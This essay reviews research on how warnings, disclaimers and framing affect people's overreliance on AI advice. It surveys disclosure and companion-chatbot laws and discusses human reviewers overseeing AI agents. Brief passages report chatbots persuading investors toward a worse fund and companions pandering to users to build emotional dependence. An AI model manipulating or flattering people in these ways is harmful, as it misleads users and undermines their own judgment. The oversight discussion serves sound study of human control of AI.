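A company can make the same AI error rate sound better or worse by how it describes it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, told some students that 20% of an AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. The students judged whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which had the same mix of colours. The students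 then classified 25 more samples without its help.

Two further experiments tested a general warning. One group read that AI systems can help reduce human error but "are not infallible" and may be biased, while the other read only the part about reducing human error. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never received AI advice. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, first with its advice and then without it.

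| Experiment | Information about AI | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI advice | 4% (AI never on) | 6% |

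Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The "20% wrong" group made fewer errors on average than the group given the accuracy message, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the AI on, the results are compatible with anything from about 19 percentage points fewer errors in the "20% wrong" group to five points more. There is stronger evidence that the "20% wrong" message worked better than giving no figure, although that difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

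In an experiment by Kim and Song, people trusted an AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations when they received any figure for its accuracy. It made no difference whether the figure was an 80% success rate or a 20% error rate. Mentioning accuracy at all may remind people that the AI can be wrong.

### Did the general warning work?

The general warning reduced errors by about 12 or 13 percentage points in the second experiment but only three in the third, where the difference was not significant. The third experiment's estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with the second's. An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate shows a reduction of about nine points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16. A warning of this kind probably helps but leaves most of the problem in place.

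The warning may also have helped after the AI was turned off. In their earlier article *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute had found that people kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. In the third new experiment, unwarned people still made significantly more of these errors after the AI was turned off than people who had never used it, but warned people did not. Vicente and Matute interpret this as evidence that the warning protected people from acquiring the AI's bias. But the most important comparison is between the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly.

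Warned participants did not seem to reject correct advice. Where the AI was right, participants who used it made errors on only about 1% or 2% of samples in every group, warned or not. But they could see the colours for themselves, so they could distrust the AI and still answer correctly. In a harder task, someone who rejects correct advice may have no better answer of their own.

Among people who had read the warning, those who used the AI made about four errors in 60 samples, while those who worked alone made about two. They were already more accurate than the AI on their own, so following it more often could only lower their scores on average.

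In the third experiment, more than four-fifths of participants in each AI-assisted group reported noticing errors in the recommendations. Those who did estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. Yet both groups accepted roughly a third of its wrong recommendations. People can therefore estimate an AI's error rate fairly accurately and still follow it when it is wrong.

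### An instruction to be sceptical

A stronger warning might tell people to question each piece of advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) of Paderborn University tested such a warning with 131 people. Some sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone and later repeated it with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in stages to about 45%, and then recovered.

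All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. The sceptical group also read that human intuition was useful for spotting those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The instruction hardly changed how often people accepted the advice. The sceptical group accepted 77% of it and the other group 78%. Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d', which here shows how well people told the two categories of picture or shape apart. Wrong advice lowered d' by about 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Correct advice raised it by 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other, and this difference was clearer. The sceptical group therefore benefited less from correct advice and was not clearly better protected against wrong advice.

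The comparison group had also read that the AI could make errors, so this result suggests that a more forceful warning adds little to a mild one. It isn't evidence that warnings in general fail.

Caution may have looked more useful in Vicente and Matute's experiments because the tasks were different. Their participants, who classified cells, were right about 97% of the time without help, while their AI was right only 83% of the time. Peters and Scharlau's participants were right about 68% of the time alone and 82% with advice, by a rough conversion from d'. Their AI was right about 80% of the time overall, so they generally did better by listening to it. The same warning could therefore help people classifying cells but harm Peters and Scharlau's participants, even if both groups responded to it in the same way.

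### Values and conflicts of interest

Some notices tell users about an AI's values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, on subjects such as their favourite food, while an AI suggested wording. Some of them first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values. The researchers based the chart on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

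Showing people a chart of the AI's values reduced the AI's share of the final text by an average of 20%. People also contributed more distinctive wording, but only if the chart didn't compare those values with their own. The researchers had expected the comparison to make people more independent.

A story about a favourite food has no correct answer, so the experiment measured reliance but not overreliance. The researchers also found that most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart. Participants therefore had little opportunity to reject only the biased ones, and they probably became less willing to accept AI text in general. That is useful to a writer who wants to keep a personal style, but it doesn't show that such a chart would help anyone find a factual error.

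In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), telling participants that a bank provided a chatbot and had an interest in their choice did not make the chatbot less influential. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. The chatbot increased the share who chose the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and reduced the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one.

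This investment choice had a wrong answer, unlike the writing tasks, and many people switched to it. The two notices may have had different effects because a writer can ignore a suggestion and keep typing, while an investor who distrusts a chatbot still has to work out what is wrong with its argument. Paid human advisers also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively than the AI.

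### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots display a permanent line saying that they can make mistakes. *Interacting with fallible AI* questions the value of such disclaimers, because the instruction to be sceptical did not improve people's decisions. But neither the paper's experiment nor Vicente and Matute's tested a line of small print beneath a chat window. Vicente and Matute's warning had a screen to itself just before the task. A permanent disclaimer is easier to overlook, and users may stop noticing it after a few days, so it probably has less effect than the full-screen warning did.

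A more basic limitation is that such a disclaimer appears beneath right and wrong answers alike. If it has any effect, it may only make people less willing to accept answers of either kind. When the AI is more accurate than they are, this lowers their accuracy on average unless the disclaimer also makes them check more carefully.

A warning may work better if it appears when someone seems to need it. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing people reasons against the AI's advice when their trust was high reduced overreliance. Showing them reasons for the advice when their trust was low reduced underreliance, and doing both improved accuracy. Slowing the interaction down also reduced overreliance but didn't help people who trusted the AI too little.

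There is some reason to focus on people with high trust in AI. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes research in which people tended to adopt an AI's answers without critical thought. This raised their accuracy when the AI was right and significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. To target high-trust users, a chatbot company would first have to estimate each user's trust, which is harder than showing everyone the same warning.

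### Statements of uncertainty

An AI can also say when it is unsure of a particular answer. This could help people admit their own ignorance, which they do less often when they have AI advice. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although its advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned them nothing, people with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers that they knew or could have worked out.

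Statements of uncertainty can make people more cautious, as Kim and colleagues found with an AI search engine. Whether that caution improves decisions depends on where the AI expresses uncertainty.

Imagine an AI that answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. A user would get 70% right alone, on easy and hard questions alike. The AI marks 25 answers as uncertain, and the user ignores its advice on those and follows it on the rest:

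- If 15 of the marked answers are wrong, the user gets 70 of the other 75 questions right and about 17 or 18 of the marked ones, for a total of about 87 or 88.
- If the AI marks answers at random, only about five of them are wrong. The user gets 60 of the other 75 right and the same 17 or 18 of the marked ones, for a total of about 77 or 78.

Following the AI every time would give a score of 80. Well-placed doubts therefore improve the user's results, while random ones make them worse, even though the AI expresses the same amount of doubt in both cases. Well-placed doubts help only if users notice them and act on them.

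### Telling people where AI fails

An AI's makers may know that the system is weak on a particular kind of question even if the system can't detect its own mistakes. Irlenbusch argues that information improves reliance only when it helps people do something specific, such as tell reliable systems from unreliable ones or understand relevant limitations. The label "AI" alone does neither. An overall accuracy figure helps people choose between systems or decide whether to use one, but it doesn't show them which answers to doubt.

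Vicente and Matute's experiments show how much a more specific warning might achieve. Their AI was wrong about every sample with one particular mix of colours and right about all the others. In the third experiment, people working alone misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. If warned participants had ignored the AI on those samples and used it on the rest, they would have made about one error in 60. They made about four, and people working alone made about two. Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning, and few real systems make errors in such a simple pattern.

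Even a specific warning can fail if people forget it or can't tell when it applies. Many of the Cadillac drivers whose training had emphasised the system's limits still came to believe, wrongly, that it would slow down for a tight curve.

### AI literacy training

Before people use AI, training could teach them where it tends to fail. Klingbeil and colleagues stress AI literacy, and Krügel and colleagues argue that people also need ethical literacy to resist a chatbot's moral advice. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they are inferred from how people responded to advice, and neither study tested training.

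Tully and colleagues' findings don't settle the matter either, because they concern willingness to use AI, and because people who choose to learn about it may already be more careful. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence, because they randomly assigned people to watch a short video about how language models work and found that viewers followed fewer self-contradictory answers. Spotting contradictions is a narrow skill, though, and would not have helped viewers detect a fluent, consistent falsehood.

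Practice with feedback may teach more than an explanation can. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, feedback more than halved how often people followed an assistant that was always wrong. But such an assistant is unusually easy to learn about. If a chatbot is reliable on most subjects and poor on one, the feedback would have to be separate for each subject, because people could miss the weakness in a single overall score. For example, a course for accountants could have them check a chatbot's answers on filling in tax forms and on tax law, then show them how many errors they missed in each.

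## What disclosure and marketing rules cover

Few companies have to train their customers to use AI, but many now have to follow rules about how they present it. Some rules concern whether people know they are dealing with AI. Others concern claims about what the AI can do, and the newest concern human-like behaviour. None of these rules addresses magical language, so a company that calls its chatbot enchanting breaks them only if it also hides that the chatbot is AI, makes false claims about it or gives it a prohibited design.

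### Identity

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's (EU's) main law on AI, requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are interacting with AI. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, makes an exception where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Other paragraphs require machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, notices about systems that recognise emotions, and labels on deepfakes.

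These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the European Union's July amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The one extension gave companies with generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). All of Article 50 now applies, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

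The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the identity notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's output, calibrate their trust and "avoid overreliance". A chatbot can comply by opening with "You are interacting with an AI system". A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant" or a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions.

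The notice is poorly suited to preventing overreliance because users don't learn from it how often the system is wrong or on which questions. Participants in most of the chatbot experiments knew they were dealing with AI, and many followed its wrong answers anyway. Klingbeil and colleagues found that this knowledge increased overreliance, though other researchers did not.

An identity notice makes more sense as protection against impersonation and fraud, which the Commission also lists among its aims. Someone about to send money to a supposed relative mainly needs to know that the caller is a machine.

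The exceptions also show that the rule has little to do with missed errors. The Commission's examples of "obvious" AI include diagnostic chatbots available only to trained health professionals, coding chatbots for professional developers, and internal assistants for trained staff. The exception is reasonable because a doctor already knows that such a system is AI, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a customer who misunderstands a shop's chatbot. The duty also doesn't cover decision-support systems that show a result without letting the user interact with them, much as the AI did in many of the advice-taking experiments. Article 14 of the Act separately covers human oversight of high-risk systems.

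An employer can comply with Article 50 and still present AI in a way that makes people careless. BCG's managers missed more errors even though they knew their "employee" was an AI.

### Claims about capability

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a special AI law to act against exaggerated claims, because it already has authority over deceptive business practices in most industries. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect which product they choose or how they use it. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

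The FTC's case against DoNotPay, an online subscription service, concerned both superlative and human-like framing. *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes the company advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" and an "AI lawyer" that could draft "ironclad" letters and contracts and challenge speeding tickets. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

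DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order, which the FTC has since made final, required the company to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also bars the company from claiming that its service can replace a professional one unless it has evidence.

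A public commenter asked for the order to also require disclaimers about possible inaccuracies and a detailed explanation of how the AI works. The FTC declined in its *DoNotPay letters to commenters*, arguing that a broad ban on misleading and unsubstantiated claims would stop the company from overstating its abilities again. The experiments on warnings give some support to both sides. A general warning probably reduces errors a little, so a disclaimer might have helped some customers, but it would not have told them which letters or contracts to distrust.

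EU consumer law has similar rules. The European Commission notes in its Article 50 guidelines that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics. Traders must also describe those characteristics clearly before a customer signs a contract. For a subscription chatbot or a virtual coach, the main characteristics may include the fact that it runs on AI. These duties apply even when the AI is obvious enough that Article 50 requires no notice.

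The directive also covers statements that are factually correct if their overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. A correct accuracy figure can mislead people when the system does worse on their own cases, as in Yin and colleagues' experiments. A company might therefore break EU law by advertising a real test score without mentioning that the test was much easier than its customers' work. However, the directive is about decisions such as whether to buy or keep a product, so it protects people less directly from accepting a wrong answer than from being talked into using AI.

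### Puffery and wonder

Both legal systems tolerate puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable people don't take it as a statement of fact. The EU directive lets advertisers make exaggerated statements that aren't meant to be taken literally, and the FTC generally doesn't pursue them either. "Feels like magic" can't be tested the way "writes contracts as well as a lawyer" can.

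The line between a metaphor and a factual claim is not always clear. "Robot lawyer" is a metaphor, but the FTC treated it as a claim that DoNotPay's product could substitute for a human lawyer. The California judge in the Tesla case likewise treated "Full Self-Driving Capability" as a description of what the car could do. Both names refer to a job that people know how to judge, so an authority can compare the product with a competent lawyer or driver, but it has no similar standard for a "wizard."

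Deception law therefore has a gap around magical framing, but the gap may not matter much. Tully and colleagues' magical description of an AI music tool barely changed people's willingness to use it. Claims about accuracy and model names, which deception law can cover, have had clearer effects. However, no one has tested whether magical language affects how often people miss errors.

The gap may encourage vague claims. A company needs evidence to say its product is 95% accurate but not to call it magical, so a cautious legal department might prefer the second claim. Users would then lose information that could help them recognise a poor system.

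Deception law also protects customers who don't overrely on a product. Someone who pays for a lawyer's skill and gets something worse has lost money, even if they check every line the product writes. But this kind of enforcement tends to come late. The FTC announced its complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024 and wanted the company to warn people who had subscribed during an earlier period.

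### Human-like behaviour

California and China have gone further by regulating companion chatbots. California's SB 243 and a New York law are among the first such laws in the United States, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that SB 243 covers AI that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, such as by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service. Most of its duties began on 1 January 2026, according to Bass, Berry & Sims.

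The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Companies must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report on it each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must regularly remind them that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

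China's rules, which five government bodies issued in April 2026, deal with dependence more directly. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules, translated in full into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), prohibit companies from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Companies also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to prolong the conversation. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

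Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a reminder after every two hours of continuous use as a requirement for users who show signs of dependence. In the full text of the rules, the reminder applies to all users, and those who show signs of dependence must also get a prominent message that the content comes from AI.

| | EU, Article 50(1) | California, SB 243 | China's measures |
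|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 (most duties) | 15 July 2026 |
| Notice that it is AI | Unless obvious | If people would be misled, and always for known minors | Always |
| Reminders | In riskier settings, according to the guidelines | At least every three hours for known minors | Every two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| Encouraging dependence | Not covered by this article | No general ban | Banned |
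| Enforcement | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Lawsuits by people who suffer injury | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and orders to stop the service |

The Chinese fines are tiny for a large company, so the power to shut down a service is probably the greater deterrent.

These laws address a different problem from users missing errors. China's measures exclude question-answering services and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot like the warm one in Yazan and colleagues' quiz experiment. Weak evidence about factual errors is also not a reason to oppose a law on emotional dependence.

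The ban on pandering to users could still make chatbots more accurate if companies respond by making companions less flattering, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training for warmth can reduce accuracy. But companies may equally respond by adding another pop-up instead of changing how companions talk to users.

Reminders that a companion is AI have the same problem as other identity notices, since most companion app users presumably know this already. People can also know they are talking to software and still think it has some kind of mind. A reminder to take a break might work better because it interrupts the session whatever the user believes. Companies could test this by randomly varying when the reminder appears and measuring how long people continue and how soon they return.

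### One rule for many cultures

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' results suggest that human-like design raises trust in Brazil but can lower it in Japan. If so, a worldwide limit on such design could protect users in Brazil but have no effect in Japan, or even raise trust there.

This objection has less force against the existing laws. Each applies within one state, country or union, so California doesn't have to choose a rule that suits Japan. The laws also leave adults free to use a chatbot with a human name, emojis and a warm manner, the features the experiment varied. The European Commission tells companies to consider social, cultural and linguistic factors when they judge whether it is obvious to their audience that a system is AI. The differences between countries are also uncertain, and neither of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' studies included participants in China.

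Differences within a country may matter more. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise China's measures for identifying vulnerable people by too simple a standard. They propose considering users' mental condition as well. A lonely adult of 40 may be at greater risk than a sociable 17-year-old, yet only the 17-year-old is barred from having a virtual partner. But companies would have to learn about users' mental condition to consider it, which creates a privacy problem. Under an earlier draft of the measures, companies were to assess users' emotions and level of dependence "so long as user privacy is protected" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

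### Acting before the evidence is complete

Supporters of these laws think the risks are already visible. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) argues that human-like services have grown rapidly and that users' emotional dependence on them has become more prominent. It also reports that, according to the Chinese regulator, China's measures are meant to help the industry develop soundly. The measures encourage companies to offer companionship to elderly people, for example. In California, the state psychiatrists' association supported an early version of SB 243, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Carnegie Endowment describes one requirement in China's draft as a common-sense step that some AI companies had failed to take while their user numbers grew exponentially.

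They can also point out that waiting for conclusive experiments might take a long time. Dependence may take months to develop, and no ethics committee would let researchers give lonely teenagers a chatbot designed to be addictive. The companies have the best data but little reason to publish it.

Opponents object mainly to how much the laws might cover. Before SB 243 became law, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it could apply to a bank's financial coach or a "study buddy" that encourages students, because either might sustain a relationship and meet a social need. A company that fears lawsuits could remove the encouragement, even if it helped students. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed the early bill. Dong and Wang support regulation but think China's measures define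 their main concepts poorly and leave it unclear which companies have which duties. Their remedies include a definition with a list of examples, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and an advance risk assessment.

Much of this disagreement is about costs and whether the remedies work. A rule is worth having if:

p × q × H > C

A rule is worth having if p × H × q is greater than C, where p is the probability that the design is harmful, H is how much harm it would do, q is the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and C is the loss the rule itself causes. Suppose the harm would be 100 units and there is a 20% chance that the design is harmful. A notice that prevents 2% of the harm has an expected benefit of 0.4 units, so it is worth having if it causes a loss of 0.1 units. A ban that prevents 80% of the harm has an expected benefit of 16 units, but it is a mistake if it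 deprives people of companionship worth 25 units.

Precaution is a reason to act when p is uncertain. It is a much weaker reason for a remedy that probably doesn't work, because a notice that prevents nothing isn't worth even a small burden. Useless notices may also teach people to ignore useful ones. The European Commission warns companies about "banner blindness".

The case for precaution is therefore stronger for some of these rules than others. Requiring evidence for accuracy claims puts little burden on an honest company, which should have tested its product anyway. A rule against companions obstructing users who want to leave is also easy to comply with, and it doesn't depend on a theory about trust. Limits on warmth or human names in ordinary chatbots would be harder to defend as protection against overtrust, because these features have small, mixed or no measured effects on reliance,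 and many people like them.

Some of the laws will also produce evidence. China requires companies to submit a safety assessment before they launch a companion service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, how old they are and how the company handles users in crisis. California's annual reports will cover suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires companies to count how often users accept a false answer.

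## Trust among people who oversee AI

Some people have the job of catching AI's mistakes, such as a radiologist who signs off a program's reading of a scan or a programmer who reviews an AI agent's code. Overtrust matters differently for them than for consumers. A consumer choosing a phone usually gains by following a chatbot's advice if it is better than their own judgment. An overseer who always follows an AI adds nothing, however good the AI is, because the job is useful only when the AI is wrong.

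Those cases tend to be rare but very harmful, often to a patient or customer rather than the reviewer. If a reviewer wrongly blocks an AI agent's action, a colleague will probably complain the same day, but the harm from a wrongly approved action may take months to appear. Reviewers can therefore learn from experience to approve more and more, even if the AI has become no safer.

Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. They had no AI to trust, so a high miss rate among people who oversee AI doesn't prove that those people trust it too much.

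### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

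None of these duties applies yet. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Vicente and Matute's participants accepted many of the AI's wrong recommendations, even though most of them noticed that it made errors.

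Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter will get past both. But reviewers who have heard the same praise for the system may miss the same false matches, and then the second reviewer adds little. The article doesn't restrict how an employer describes the system to the reviewers.

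### Ten harmful actions in a thousand

An organisation could easily miss that its reviewers trust an AI too much. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 actions by an AI agent, 10 of them harmful. A wary reviewer catches eight of the harmful actions and wrongly flags about 50 (5%) of the 990 harmless ones. A trusting reviewer catches five and wrongly flags about 10 (1%). The table also includes a reviewer who approves everything.

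| | Wary | Trusting | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | About 50 | About 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the AI | About 94% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | About 94.9% | 98.5% | 99% |

The trusting reviewer misses more than twice as many harmful actions as the wary reviewer but has a higher accuracy score, and the reviewer who does no work has the highest. Agreement is an equally misleading measure. A manager who saw only the last two rows might ask the wary reviewer to be more like the others.

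The two reviewers who check the actions are about equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones (d' = 2.5 and 2.3). They differ mainly in how suspicious they must be before they flag an action, and a flattering description of the AI could plausibly change that threshold.

The organisation has to count missed harms separately to discover the problem, which takes a long time when harmful actions are this rare. The difference between catching eight out of 10 and catching five could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between catch rates of 80% and 50%, the organisation would need about 40 harmful actions per reviewer, or some 4,000 actions in all. It could reach that number sooner by planting harmful actions whose effects it can block. It shouldn't plant too many, because reviewers who meet an error every few minutes may be more alert than usual.

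### Automation bias in professionals

Expertise doesn't always protect people from a machine's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. They also had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three agreed. The number of such incidents has risen since 2015, but their share of all reported incidents has been fairly steady. This is consistent with people using AI more rather than checking it less.

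In a 2025 experiment, doctors trained in AI still did worse when an AI's advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

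This difference probably overstates automation bias, because the doctors with flawed advice also lacked good advice in those three cases. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the loss came from being misled. The experiment also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the bias without eliminating it. Half of the cases contained errors, so the results may not apply to supervisors who see one error in a hundred cases.

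Two earlier experiments with professionals varied the label on the advice, whereas Qazi and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 doctors chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, though human experts had written all of it. The radiologists among them rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI. But inaccurate advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse under either label, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not protect them.

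In a test of 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also found no sign that officials followed an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. The officials may have been unusually wary because the study took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm to look for benefits fraud.

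The BCG experiment comes closest to testing how framing affects overseers, but its managers may have missed more of the AI "employee's" errors because they felt less responsible, rather than because they trusted it more. No known experiment has described an AI to professional reviewers as magical, or exaggerated its abilities, and then counted the harms they missed. The claim that such framing affects overseers as it does lay users is therefore an inference.

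Magical framing could influence professionals either less or more than newcomers. Professionals know their subject and may have seen the system fail, so a slogan should influence them less. But they also work under time pressure and hear about the AI from their employer, whom they have more reason to take seriously than an advertisement. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that organisations that treat an AI as authoritative can signal to staff that oversight is unnecessary.

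### True claims that sound miraculous

People who oversee AI can no longer safely dismiss a claim about it just because it sounds like magic, since some such claims are now true. AI systems have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and have helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

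It is hard to work out what these achievements imply about other tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But each question belonged to a family of four similar ones. When a model had to answer all four correctly on repeated tries, the same five averaged only 86%.

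Each of those five models got at least one right answer in every family, so their failures were lapses rather than a lack of ability. The gap between occasional and consistent success was much wider for weaker models. One got at least one right answer in nearly every family but was consistently right in only about 19% of them. A supervisor could watch a genuine success from such a model and still learn very little about what it will do next time.

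These results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues looked for failures that would seem absurd and kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. However, they tested only single questions, and small error rates matter more in long jobs. If an AI agent performs each step correctly 97% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

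The errors were also concentrated, and knowing where is more useful to an overseer than knowing an average. Questions that required visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text questions. A reviewer who knew this could check an agent's reading of charts and screenshots closely and spend less time on its arithmetic.

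The Navier–Stokes work also shows that people can sometimes use an AI's results without trusting the AI. A proof checker is a simple program that verifies each step of a proof, so people don't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Overseers of hiring software or medical advice have no equivalent of a proof checker, so they have to base their trust on records of past performance.

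### Trusting AI too little

Silly mistakes can also make people trust AI too little. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an algorithm falls quickly when it makes mistakes, especially on tasks that seem easy. A manager who sees a model miscount coffee mugs may conclude that the code it writes is worthless. That inference would be as poor as trusting the model to count mugs because it can prove theorems.

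Overseers who trust an AI too little also do harm. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning of cancer makes a serious mistake, even if suspicion of the software would be sensible in other cases. In the example of the thousand actions, someone who flagged everything would catch every harmful action but also stop 990 harmless ones, so the organisation might as well not use the AI.

The wary reviewer prevents three more harmful actions than the trusting reviewer but raises about 40 more false alarms. The extra caution is worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. This is easily true if the agent might delete a hospital's records, but the trusting reviewer does the job better if the worst the agent can do is send a badly formatted email.

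False alarms also cause problems that this calculation doesn't include. Only about one in seven of the wary reviewer's flags is correct, compared with one in three of the trusting reviewer's. Whoever investigates the flags may start to ignore them, and some of the eight harmful actions the wary reviewer caught could then go ahead.

### Hiding names from evaluators

Organisations often decide which model to trust by asking people to rate several. Morabito and colleagues found, using false descriptions, that such ratings partly reflect what people expected. Accurate descriptions don't remove the problem, because people whose model matched its description still rated it slightly lower after using it. Anyone comparing models should therefore assign them to raters at random and hide their names and advertised scores until the rating is finished.

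Expectations are less of a problem on LMArena, a public leaderboard that shows voters two answers and names the models only after the vote. Morabito and colleagues took two of their three capability scores from it. Each participant in the experiment used one named model, which is more like a customer survey or a company's pilot project.

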